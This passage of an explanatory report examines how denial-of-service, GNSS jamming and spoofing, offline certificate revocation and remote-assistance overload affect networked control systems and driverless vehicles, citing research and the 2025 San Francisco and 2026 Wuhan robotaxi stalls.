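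Stability here means that all errors stay within some limit and die away if noise and disturbances do, but the limit may be wider than the road. Both attacks meet this condition. In Feng and Tesi's example system, errors can grow about 4.5-fold a second. At that rate, an initial measurement error of 10 centimetres could reach 26 centimetres during the 0.65-second attack, which would leave a car in its lane, but more than 10 metres during the 3.1-second attack, which would take the car out of it.

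### A controller beside the actuators or far away

To reach the limit of 1, the controller has to keep working when no measurements arrive. It runs a copy of the system's equations, starting from the last measurement, and calculates its commands from the predicted state. Each new measurement replaces the prediction.

Feng and Tesi simulated this over 50 seconds with an attack that blocked communication for a total of 38.8 seconds in 52 bursts, causing about 80% of transmissions to fail. The sum in their condition was 0.88. The predicting controller kept the system stable, but a simpler controller, which held its last command until the next measurement, lost control. In other simulations, the simpler controller tolerated failure rates of up to about 40%, far above what its theoretical guarantee covers.

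The result assumes that the controller is *co-located*, meaning that it sits beside the actuators (the motors, brakes or valves that carry out its commands) and connects to them by a dedicated wire. A *remote* controller, such as one in a data centre, also has to send its commands over the network. If an attacker blocks that link, the commands do not reach the actuators, however accurate the controller's predictions are.

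Feng and Tesi (2017), in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service*, narrow the difference with *command buffering*. Each message carries a series of commands for the coming steps, and the actuator stores them. During an attack it works through the stored commands and, once they run out, holds the last one. If each message holds h commands spaced δ seconds apart, the system is stable when

hδ > [ω₂ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] × (Q + Δ)

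Here ω₁ describes how quickly the system settles while it has stored commands, and ω₂ describes how quickly it can deteriorate once they run out. The buffer does not have to cover the whole gap, because the system can recover from a short time without new commands. As the buffer gets longer, the remote controller's limit approaches that of the co-located one.

In the paper's example, ω₂ is about thirty times ω₁, so the buffer must cover about 97% of the longest gap. With commands 0.1 seconds apart, the two attacks in the table above would require 7 and 31 stored commands.

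In Feng and Tesi's simulation, a randomly generated attack blocked about 70% of transmissions. The system became unstable without a buffer but stayed stable with 5 stored commands, although their formula gave 50. They attribute the difference to the formula's worst-case assumptions. Because the attack was random, the result is weak evidence about an attacker who uses all the permitted blocking time in one long gap. A designer who expects such an attacker has reason to store closer to 50 commands.

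A longer buffer cannot supply new information, because its commands are computed from the last measurement that got through. If a child runs into the road half a second after that measurement, the vehicle still follows commands computed for an empty street. A co-located controller has the same problem if its only sensors are at the far end of the blocked link. In traffic, on-board sensors protect better than any amount of prediction.

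### Models that may not fit

Feng and Tesi assume linear equations, in which doubling the cause doubles the effect. Cars and drones behave roughly like this for small movements, but not when a tyre skids or a motor reaches full power. *Quantized State Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2021) applies the same attack model to nonlinear systems.

The predictions also require equations that match the real machine, and a drone's behaviour changes with its load. *Data-driven control of network systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that design a controller from recorded behaviour, without a known model. One of these methods achieves the maximum resilience to denial of service. The methods still apply mainly to linear systems, and the recordings have to be varied enough to show how the machine responds.

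Some tasks can tolerate almost any amount of blocking. *Resilient Extremum Seeking Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2026) studies a controller that finds the best setting for a process by making small changes and observing the result. In simulation, it still found that setting when attacks were active 90% of the time, but more slowly. Blocked messages only delayed the result because the simulated process did not drift while the controller waited, as a hovering drone would.

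The assumption about the attacker is harder to justify. It requires values for T, τ_D, κ and η, but a defender usually knows little about the attacker beforehand, as Sun, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Real-time Estimation of DoS Duration and Frequency for Security Control*. They estimate the long-run limits during the attack by assuming slightly more than the worst seen so far. For example, if a system has been blocked for at most 50% of the time, one possible setting puts the limit at 55%.

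The estimate provably becomes reliable after a finite time, but that time could be longer than the journey. The method also leaves out κ and η, and the longest gap in data depends on both. If an attacker blocks nothing for an hour and then everything for a minute, the blocked share of time rises only to 1.6%, even though the vehicle has had no data for a minute.

Sun and colleagues exclude three kinds of attacker: those who block nearly all the time, those who start attacks infinitely often, and those whose individual attacks have no maximum length. They consider such attackers extremely powerful and rare. That is plausible for a large network, but a cheap jammer left switched on may come close to the first kind for a single drone while the drone is in range.

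Timing also matters within the limits. In the simulations of *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a jammer that had learned when to block a drone's control link did better than one that blocked it at regular intervals, even when its observations of the drone were noisy.

### Tests on drones and vehicles

Recent tests with real machines have mostly measured ordinary delays and losses. Seisa, Pagliari and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot*, flew a drone in a working mine in northern Sweden. The drone worked out its own position, while a computer on the surface calculated its commands and sent them over a private 5G network. A person chose the waypoints. Data took 9.5 ms on average to reach the computer, and 34 ms at most. Commands took 6.5 ms on average to return, and 27 ms at most.

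Seisa and colleagues conclude that the round trip, including computing time, stayed below the maximum for stable flight, but they do not state that maximum. In *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025), a simulated drone flying in a circle was stable with a delay of 60 ms and unstable with 70 ms. The limit would differ for another drone or controller, but it can be a few hundredths of a second, far less than either gap in the worked example. A drone like this therefore needs a fast controller on board to survive an attack on its link.

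The mine's network may also have been unusually good. *ReDrone5G* (2026) did not consistently meet its delay targets in flights over a public 5G network. A private network had a lower average delay, but the delay of control messages varied more. In *6G NeXt* (2026), the connection to a drone steered from the ground at a model airfield in Germany weakened in places where distance could not explain it. This could be critical if the drone had to avoid a collision there.

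Late commands do the most harm while a drone is already correcting a large error. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) measured computing delays on a Raspberry Pi computer and replayed them in a simulated flight. In one run, 13 of 178 commands (7%) missed their 20 ms deadline just after a sudden change of target, and the drone failed. Slow computing caused these delays, but an attacker who could see the manoeuvre might delay commands at the same moment.

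*ConvoyNext* (2025) ran small model vehicles in a convoy and dropped some of the messages between them. It measured the error in the distance between vehicles, using the value that the error stayed below 95% of the time. That value was nearly three times as large with 10% of messages lost as with none lost, 18 times as large with 40% lost, and more than 23 times as large with 50% lost.

*Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) comes closer to a real attack. In this study, which connects a vehicle to a simulation, the attacker floods a roadside unit with messages about vehicles that do not exist. The attacker cannot alter or forge the control messages, but the flood can delay them by several hundred milliseconds to several seconds, which breaks the controller's timing assumptions. The proposed remedy is for vehicles to share what they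 intend to do next. Like command buffering, this gives the receiver information to act on during a gap, for as long as the sender keeps to its plan.

Remote control is safest where the process is slow. According to *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a short outage may be tolerable if the cloud only supervises, but catastrophic if it controls fast movements and the machine has no local fallback. According to the review, engineers also do not yet know how to certify that a machine will hand control back safely when the cloud service returns after an attack.

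## How does missing data open the way to further attacks?

Feng and Tesi's guarantees for control under denial of service assume that the first measurement to get through after a gap is genuine. An attacker may cause the gap precisely to make that first measurement a false one. A car that has lost its satellite signal, its list of withdrawn certificates or its link to a monitoring centre has also lost a way of recognising false data.

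Designers choose in advance whether a system that cannot complete a check will let the action through (*fail-open*) or refuse it (*fail-closed*). For example, in a power cut, an electric lock on a fire exit should open, while one on a vault should stay shut. Anyone who can block a check can get past it if it fails open, or halt the service if it fails closed. An accident can also halt a fail-closed service, as when an outage at the cloud provider AWS kept customers from signing in.

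### Jamming, then spoofing

A satellite receiver picks out each satellite by comparing the incoming radio noise with a copy of that satellite's code. Once it finds a match, it *locks on* and follows it, so a false signal that arrives later has to displace the true one. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, list ways to do this. An attacker can overpower the true signal, slowly draw the receiver away from it, use codes that the receiver isn't tracking, or jam the receiver first. Jamming breaks the lock, so the receiver has to search again, and a strong false signal is then easier to find than the faint true one.

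Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, tested jamming followed by spoofing on an Android phone in a shielded box, using signals for three walks of about 1.5 km. At a simulated distance of around ten metres from the jammer, the phone lost the true signals completely. The researchers then switched off the jammer and transmitted a false route that began where the phone was supposed to be, and the phone locked on to it. They found it hard to get the same result without jamming, by gradually raising the false signal's power.

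Tests on other phones support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that first tried to make three phones report a position 144 km away. The phones mostly either lost satellite positioning or kept working normally. The team then tested 18 phones, jamming them first and reducing the distance to 12 km. These phones were much more likely to report the false position. Because the team changed the phones, the distance and the jamming together, the results do not show how much the jamming contributed.

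A receiver fails open if it accepts whatever signal it finds after jamming. A fail-closed receiver would not rely on satellite positions after any interference until another source confirmed them. Cheap receivers can detect interference well enough to support this rule, but they often cannot tell what kind it is. Kriezis and colleagues tested receivers costing under $400 at Jammertest, an annual field trial in Norway with deliberate interference. During spoofing, the receivers flagged interference more than 99.5% of the time. They correctly labelled it as spoofing 53% to 67% of the time when they also used geostationary satellites, and almost never with GPS satellites alone. One reason is that the receivers had often not locked on to the false signals, so there was nothing to classify. The receivers were stationary under an open sky, so the figures may not apply to a moving car.

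The fail-closed rule also means that a short burst of jamming can leave a car without satellite positioning for much longer than the burst lasts.

Aviation's established remedy is *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. With a fifth it can test whether the measurements agree, and with a sixth it can identify which one is wrong. This method suits a single faulty satellite, but a spoofer that replaces every signal can make them all agree on the same false position.

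Liu and Papadimitratos therefore extended RAIM by adding data from motion sensors and estimates of the distance to Wi-Fi routers and mobile masts. On data from phones in moving cars at Jammertest, their method caught 86% to 90% of false positions at a setting that also flagged 10% of correct ones. It took about four seconds on average to detect an attack, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres. If the system checks one position a second, it raises about six false alarms a minute, far too many for a car that stops at each one.

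Cryptographic signatures on satellite signals would make forgery harder. But *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) notes that the vast majority of receivers cannot yet check them, and that an attacker can still record genuine signals and replay them. Replayed signals arrive late, and according to *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025), a receiver with an accurate clock and a record of its recent position may detect the sudden shift in time. An attacker can avoid this shift by delaying each satellite's signal separately, so that the receiver's calculated position changes but its time does not.

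### Forced downgrade

Many systems switch to a second data source when they lose the first. If the second is easier to forge, an attacker can jam the first to force the switch and then supply false data.

Phones can estimate their position from nearby Wi-Fi routers, whose locations they look up in a database. Liu and Papadimitratos continuously jammed satellite reception and used an ordinary Wi-Fi router to replay the identifying signals of routers in another place. The phones reported the false location, and neither Android nor iOS devices warned that they were relying on network signals alone. The equipment is cheaper than a satellite spoofer, partly because Wi-Fi signals need no precise timing.

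Wi-Fi positioning can also protect a phone. The team that tested three phones suspected it was one reason they resisted spoofing. It helps only if the phone compares the Wi-Fi and satellite positions and acts on a disagreement. When Liu and Papadimitratos spoofed satellite signals on several frequencies, network positioning gave a different answer, yet the phone's location service still reported a position near the false one. It gave the satellite data more weight because they appeared more precise.

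An attack on the main source can even damage the backup. Phones help build the database of router locations by reporting which routers they detect and where. At Jammertest, phones with false positions sent incorrect reports. Errors in network positioning were usually within 200 metres before this, but those caused by the attacks were mostly between 600 and 700 metres.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* finds that most small commercial drones either navigate by GPS alone or lack other sensors good enough for a long GPS outage. It suggests camera navigation as a backup, which tracks visible features of the surroundings. A radio transmitter cannot forge those features, though darkness or fog can hide them.

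Protocols can have the same weakness. In 2014, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz described an attack on web browsers in *This POODLE Bites*. When a secure connection failed, browsers retried with older versions of the protocol. An attacker who could make connections fail could force a browser to use a version from the 1990s and exploit a flaw in it. Browser makers responded by removing the old version. This remedy is fail-closed, because a browser without the old version can't connect to a site that supports nothing newer.

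Old protocols may be harder to abandon in vehicles. Hamad and Steinhorst point out that autonomous systems will have to work with older equipment that may lack modern security, and with partners whose security would otherwise be unacceptable. They call for a clear way for such systems to reach agreement, but report no downgrade attack on a vehicle.

### A signed message after a week offline

Connected vehicles broadcast signed messages about their movements and the hazards they detect. An authority issues each vehicle certificates showing that its signing keys are legitimate. If a vehicle sends false messages, the authority can *revoke* its certificates. The vehicle's signatures remain mathematically valid, so other vehicles need a separate way to learn of the revocation.

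*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the US design, which sends vehicles lists of revoked certificates. Under the European standard, a revoked vehicle instead gets no new certificates, and its existing ones are left to expire. In both systems, revoked certificates can keep working for a time. Authorities would issue lists perhaps once a day, according to *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009), and a vehicle out of coverage may wait much longer to receive one. With expiry, a revoked vehicle can keep using its certificates for up to seven days if it stores a week's supply, and up to three years if the manufacturer loads three years' worth in advance, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022).

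Suppose a driverless car has spent a week in an underground garage without reception. It then drives along a rural road, still out of coverage, and receives a message from a vehicle ahead. The signature is correct and the certificate has not expired, but the car's revocation list is a week old, so the car cannot tell whether the certificate has been revoked since. The harm from wrongly trusting or rejecting the message depends on its content.

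| Message | Fail-open, and the sender was revoked | Fail-closed, and the sender was honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Stopped vehicle around the bend" | The car brakes for nothing and the car behind may hit it | The car finds out only when its own sensors detect the vehicle |
| "The oncoming lane is clear" | The car pulls out into traffic | The car stays behind a slow lorry |

If the authority revoked one certificate in 10,000 during the week, a car that refused all messages would ignore 9,999 honest vehicles to keep out one bad one. But this ratio understates the danger of accepting all messages, because a revoked vehicle can send far more of them than its neighbours, and its owner can deliberately drive where coverage is poor or jam the link that delivers the revocation lists.

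A human driver makes both options less risky. A driver who is told that the car cannot verify a warning might slow down, look around the bend and decide whether to trust it, and that decision would apply to only one message on one road. People also make mistakes. Argo and colleagues cite an experiment in which false phone directions led a driver as much as 1 km from the intended destination without the driver noticing.

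One reasonable rule for a driverless car is to slow down in response to an unverified warning but never to treat an unverified message as permission for a manoeuvre. This limits the harm from a forged message, although forged warnings could still hold up traffic.

### Closing the gap, and the clock it depends on

More frequent updates shorten the gap. *SALT-V* (2025) proposes that roadside units broadcast a signed time and compressed revocation data, typically once a second. The compression uses a Bloom filter, which never misses a revoked certificate but wrongly matches a small share of valid ones. For n revocations and a false-match rate p, the filter needs −n ln p / (ln 2)² bits. With 10,000 revocations and one false match in a thousand, that is about 18 kilobytes. The car in the example could catch up soon after reaching its first roadside unit, but it would have to check that unit's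 certificate while its revocation data was still out of date.

*Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2020) proposes sending each vehicle only the revocation list entries for its region and the length of its trip. The smaller download helps when connections are brief, but a vehicle with no connection still can't receive the entries.

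*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach, in which a vehicle must keep receiving updates to continue sending valid messages. A protected chip in each vehicle signs and timestamps the vehicle's messages. The authority regularly broadcasts *heartbeats*, signed messages that contain the current time and the latest revocations. The chip's clock advances only when the chip receives a heartbeat, and the chip stops signing if the heartbeat lists one of its certificates.

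Suppose the authority revokes a vehicle at noon and the vehicle's owner blocks every later heartbeat. The chip's clock cannot pass 12:00:00, so the chip cannot sign a message with a later time. Other vehicles reject messages more than 30 seconds old by their own clocks. Those clocks may run up to 30 seconds behind, so the vehicles could accept a message as late as 12:01:00. In general, the limit is twice the permitted age of a message. The researchers proved this limit with a program that checks security protocols.

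They also simulated 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, over a network that delivered only 20% of heartbeats on time. The median time from a vehicle's revocation to its last accepted message was 17 seconds if it passed on every heartbeat and 32 seconds if it blocked those naming it. All revocations took effect within the 60-second limit.

Under this scheme, a chip that detects it is more than 30 seconds behind a fresh message shuts down, and the authority has to restore it. Our car, a week behind, would therefore shut down on receiving its first fresh message unless it had already synchronised with the authority and checked its own status. Scopelliti and colleagues suggest short limits for cities and longer ones for places with poor coverage. With a 15-minute limit, a revoked vehicle could remain active for half an hour.

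They argue that jamming does little extra harm, because a jammed vehicle is cut off anyway. This seems too optimistic for short attacks. With a 30-second limit, slightly more than 30 seconds of jamming could lock out an honest vehicle until the authority restored it, long after the jammer had gone.

Expiry dates depend on clocks too. An attacker can set a car's clock back to make expired certificates look valid again, or forward to make honest vehicles' certificates look expired. Many devices take their time from satellites, so spoofing can change both time and position. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes a test at Jammertest in which both jumped together once the spoofer's power passed about a tenth of a watt. Leaked signals can also change a device's time by accident. Argo and colleagues report that at a navigation conference in Portland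 in 2017, phones within about ten metres of a badly sealed signal simulator showed the wrong date or time.

A protected clock inside the car is harder to change from outside. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) proposes using the clock in a common type of security chip as a "dead man's switch" that disables a key unless someone renews its licence. But the chip guarantees only that its clock advances while the chip has power. If the chip had no power during the car's week in the garage, its clock could be a week slow, and a certificate that expired on the second day would still look valid.

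### Monitoring that goes blind

An intruder who floods a car's internal network or repeatedly guesses a password will normally set off alarms at the company's security operations centre. If the intruder first jams the car's mobile connection, staff see only a car that appears to have lost coverage. Hamad and Steinhorst give no examples or measurements of such an attack, so how much an intruder would gain is unknown.

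A fail-closed car would stop whenever it lost contact with the centre, even in an ordinary dead spot. A fail-open car would keep driving unmonitored. It could store its alarms and send them later, which would help investigators but might come too late to prevent harm. An intruder who gained control could also delete the alarms before the connection returned. Office staff could phone someone to check a machine that had stopped reporting, but a driverless car has nobody on board to call.

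The centre could treat every loss of contact as an alarm. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each lose contact five times a day, that would produce 5,000 alarms a day. Checking whether neighbouring cars have also lost contact could rule some of them out. Argo and colleagues describe a similar test for satellite signals. It attributes the loss to jamming if every phone in a small area loses signal strength, and to an obstruction if only a few do. In trials it detected a jammer but also raised several false alarms, and it could mistake a group of people walking into a building for jamming.

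## Is stopping a safe answer to lost data?

A driverless car that can no longer rely on its data usually slows down and stops. A stationary car needs almost no data, so stopping helps even when nobody knows why the data went missing. Stopping unnecessarily is also less harmful than driving on without knowing what is ahead, because it delays passengers by a few minutes but avoids the risk that the moving car may hit someone.

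A car stopped in a traffic lane is still a hazard because another vehicle may hit it. But other drivers can usually steer around a single stopped car, and the company can send someone to collect it.

This reasoning depends on cars stopping at different times. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,500 stops unexpectedly for ten minutes a day. If the stops have separate causes, about ten cars are stationary at any moment, scattered across the city. If a single event causes them all, 1,500 cars are stationary during the same ten minutes. The average car loses the same amount of time in both cases, so safety figures per car or per mile would not show the difference. The Next Web (2026) calls such simultaneous stops "correlated failure". They are new for cars, but a signalling fault can halt every train on a line, so the article exaggerates when it argues that conventional transport has nothing like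 them.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog built up.

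Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above usual and answers began to take longer. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

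Some accounts, including a summary of a March 2026 public hearing by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), put the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500. That is probably the number of stops, not cars. According to Waymo's filing, the 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car, and ordinary traffic caused some of them. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the others, in at least 63 cases according to SFCTA.

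A few cars that stopped in bad places caused much of the harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. During a fire near Grant Avenue, another Waymo car blocked the whole street in front of a fire unit. The dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that evening, one lasting 53 minutes, and spent most of the time on hold.

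The blackout also tied up the people who could have cleared the streets. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day. Waymo had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own premises had lost power.

The city's records don't entirely match Waymo's timeline. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic there, well before the cars' reported difficulties began. Most reports from the public and city staff came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides does not clear the streets at once, because each car still has to find a parking place or cross more dark junctions on its way to the depot.

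The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

### How remote assistance overflows

A fleet can cope for hours and then stop working. If 1,500 cars share 60 remote assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, the assistants can give 120 answers a minute.

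Let each car ask for help once in every T minutes of driving. If D cars are driving, they send D/T requests a minute. While the total stays below 120, a car waits only the 30 seconds that its own answer takes. When it goes higher, cars pile up until so few are still driving that their requests match what the assistants can handle. That happens when

D/T = 120, so D = 120T

and the remaining 1,500 − 120T cars are standing still. The table gives averages and ignores random variation.

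| How often each car asks | Cars waiting | Time until the answer | Assistants needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | About 12 | 30 seconds | 13 |
| Every 10 minutes | About 300 | 2.5 minutes | 72 |
| Every 2 minutes | About 1,260 | 10.5 minutes | 300 |

The tipping point is one request every 12 minutes. As the rate rises from one an hour to that point, requests increase nearly fivefold, but only 60 cars end up waiting. After that, every minute taken off the interval strands another 120 cars. A manager who watched only the number of waiting cars would get little warning. Waymo described several quiet hours followed by a rapid deterioration, which fits this pattern, although heavier evening traffic could also have caused it.

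The example also understates the problem because it assumes that stopped cars lead to no new requests. On a real street, they block other cars, which may then ask for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, observes that some of the robotaxis in pictures from San Francisco were blocking one another. Smith suspects that companies also sort and assign requests badly, which can cause self-reinforcing delays beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

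Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) has since reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of 17 February 2026. That is one assistant for about every 43 cars, compared with one for every 25 in the example. At the hearing in San Francisco two weeks later, the company declined to give the ratio. If each request took 30 seconds to answer and the whole fleet was driving, 70 assistants would be fully occupied when each car sent a request about once every 21 minutes.

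It is unknown how close Waymo normally comes to that limit. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often their vehicles request help, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told the senator only that the average time to an answer was "a matter of seconds". It added that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an assistant replies, which would shorten the queue considerably.

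Judging by the published numbers, dark signals alone probably did not overwhelm the assistants. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place in the hour before the suspension and each had produced one request, the assistants would have received 117 requests a minute. Seventy assistants could just manage that at 30 seconds per request if no other city needed them. The crossings were actually more spread out. Either answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or cars sent several requests per crossing, or far fewer than 70 assistants were available. The last is plausible because, according to the letter, each type of request goes only to assistants with the right certification. Staffing may also have been different in December.

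This gives some support to the view of Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He also said, in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

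The division between software and management is less clear than that, because the software made the cars wait. Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. In San Francisco, some cars waiting for an answer stayed at the junction, so a late answer may have obstructed traffic more than a lost connection would have. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks must remain safe if an assistant fails to respond "for whatever reason", for instance by pulling off the freeway. A time limit on each question would have a similar effect in a city, as long as the car has somewhere to go when the time runs out.

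According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has arguably not reached a minimal risk condition. On this view, it should not count as "level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that needs no human to take over within its permitted area. Smith has spent four years campaigning for the industry's definition to include a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop.

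### Waymo's fixes

Waymo has set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can react before the queue forms. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells cars there what to expect and reduces the number of confirmations they request. At the hearing, the company reported more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

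The regional mark is probably the more effective measure, because it removes requests instead of answering them faster. In the example, lengthening the interval from two minutes to thirty would cut the number of waiting cars from 1,260 to about 25. But the mark addresses only a cause that Waymo now knows about, and an earthquake or a flood would raise other questions. The mark also has to reach the cars over a mobile network that may have lost power. It gives intruders something new to falsify, though a false mark would do little harm if the cars still obeyed every working signal they detected.

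Hurrying the assistants is also risky. The Markey report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. All the companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan and could not move. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters (2026). The police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) reports that some passengers waited for hours and that videos appeared to show other vehicles running into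 the back of stopped cars.

Passengers who asked for help had very different experiences. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports one passenger's account of a car that stalled after a turn and displayed a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, who said there was a network fault, and got out. Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly but was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

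Neither Baidu nor the government has published a detailed explanation of the outage, and nothing published points to an attack. Two days after the outage, a Wuhan transport official promised that the findings would be made public, but in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. Both Chinese outlets call it a cloud failure. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that abnormal cloud communication or a software flaw had set off a "safe stop" in many cars at once. That would explain the pattern well, but it is a guess.

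If the analysts are right, the cars in Wuhan and San Francisco failed in different ways. In San Francisco the cars could still drive, and most eventually did, so the damage depended on how quickly the assistants answered. In Wuhan the cars stayed where they were until someone dealt with them, and more assistants would have helped only if the cars could still receive their advice.

In response to the Baidu outage, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Star based on unnamed sources. Companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new test projects or enter new cities, and three government agencies called on local authorities to review safety. According to a second Bloomberg report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026),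 the review finished in late June and some cities gradually began to issue permits again. By early August, passengers could book Apollo Go cars in three outlying districts of Wuhan.

### The stop as a target

A jammer can make a driverless car stop without breaking into its software, and sometimes a traffic cone can do the same. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco placed cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, and each car stood still until somebody removed the cone.

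A traffic cone stops one car, whereas a jammer may stop several at a place the attacker chooses, perhaps the street outside a fire station. An attack on the company's servers may affect the whole fleet, but the attacker has less control over where each car stops.

An attacker could also disrupt remote assistance by cutting off the assistants instead of adding questions. Suppose each car in the example fleet asks for help once every half hour. With 60 assistants, about 25 cars are waiting at any time. If an attack on a call centre cuts off 40 assistants, the other 20 can give only 40 answers a minute, and the number of waiting cars rises to 300, even though the cars and their connections are unaffected. Waymo guards against this by running four centres in different places and automatically transferring work when one fails. This helps unless the centres share a weakness, such as the software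 that assigns requests.

Encryption does as little against lost data as it does against delay attacks. Waymo encrypts the connection between its cars and its remote assistants, and Aurora says nobody inside or outside the company can steer its trucks remotely, but these measures only protect a vehicle from false instructions.

Neither outage shows that such an attack is easy. Anyone able to black out a third of a city could do far more harm than delay its traffic. The Wuhan outage is more worrying because the fault may have been in a single company's systems. Whether an outsider could reproduce it depends on the cause. While the cause stays secret, other companies cannot check their fleets for the same weakness. Baidu may have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it has less reason once it has repaired the fault.

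It is better to make stopping less useful to an attacker than to design cars that ignore missing data and keep driving, since an attacker could lead those cars into a collision. A car that pulls into a side street blocks less traffic than one that halts at a junction, and a company can limit how many of its cars enter the same few streets. A car with enough working equipment on board can also avoid stopping.

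### Machines that cannot stop

An aeroplane cannot pull over as a car can, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. Its designers and operators therefore have to decide in advance where it will go if it loses contact. When the radio fails in a crewed aircraft, the pilot follows published rules about route and altitude, and air traffic controllers keep other aircraft out of the way.

Drones have *lost-link procedures* for when they lose the radio connection to their pilot. A small drone typically waits a few seconds in case the link returns, then climbs to a preset height, flies back to its launch point and lands. A larger one may circle at an agreed place before flying a programmed route to a landing site. In US airspace, it can also transmit the code 7400 to alert controllers to the lost link.

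Other people can plan around such a procedure because they know it beforehand. A controller who sees the code has a good idea of what the drone will do next. The ambulance crew in San Francisco had no comparable information about the car in front of them, and neither did the dispatcher who was on hold.

The procedure can be attacked too. Jamming the control link starts the return flight, and an attacker who also spoofs the satellite signal can influence where it ends. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* in 2011 that Iran had captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone by jamming its link to force it onto autopilot and then feeding it false positions. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence has settled the matter.

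If the attacker jams satellite navigation as well as the link, the drone cannot find its way home and can only hover, drift or land where it is. Landing is a drone's closest equivalent to a car's emergency stop, but it is more dangerous over a crowd or a motorway. Hovering only postpones the choice until the battery runs low.

### What the rules require

Most rules on fallback deal with one vehicle at a time. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on a motorway while a driver remains ready to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to do so, the car must slow down and stop with its hazard lights on. Because the driver is in the car, they can still take over if the mobile connection is lost.

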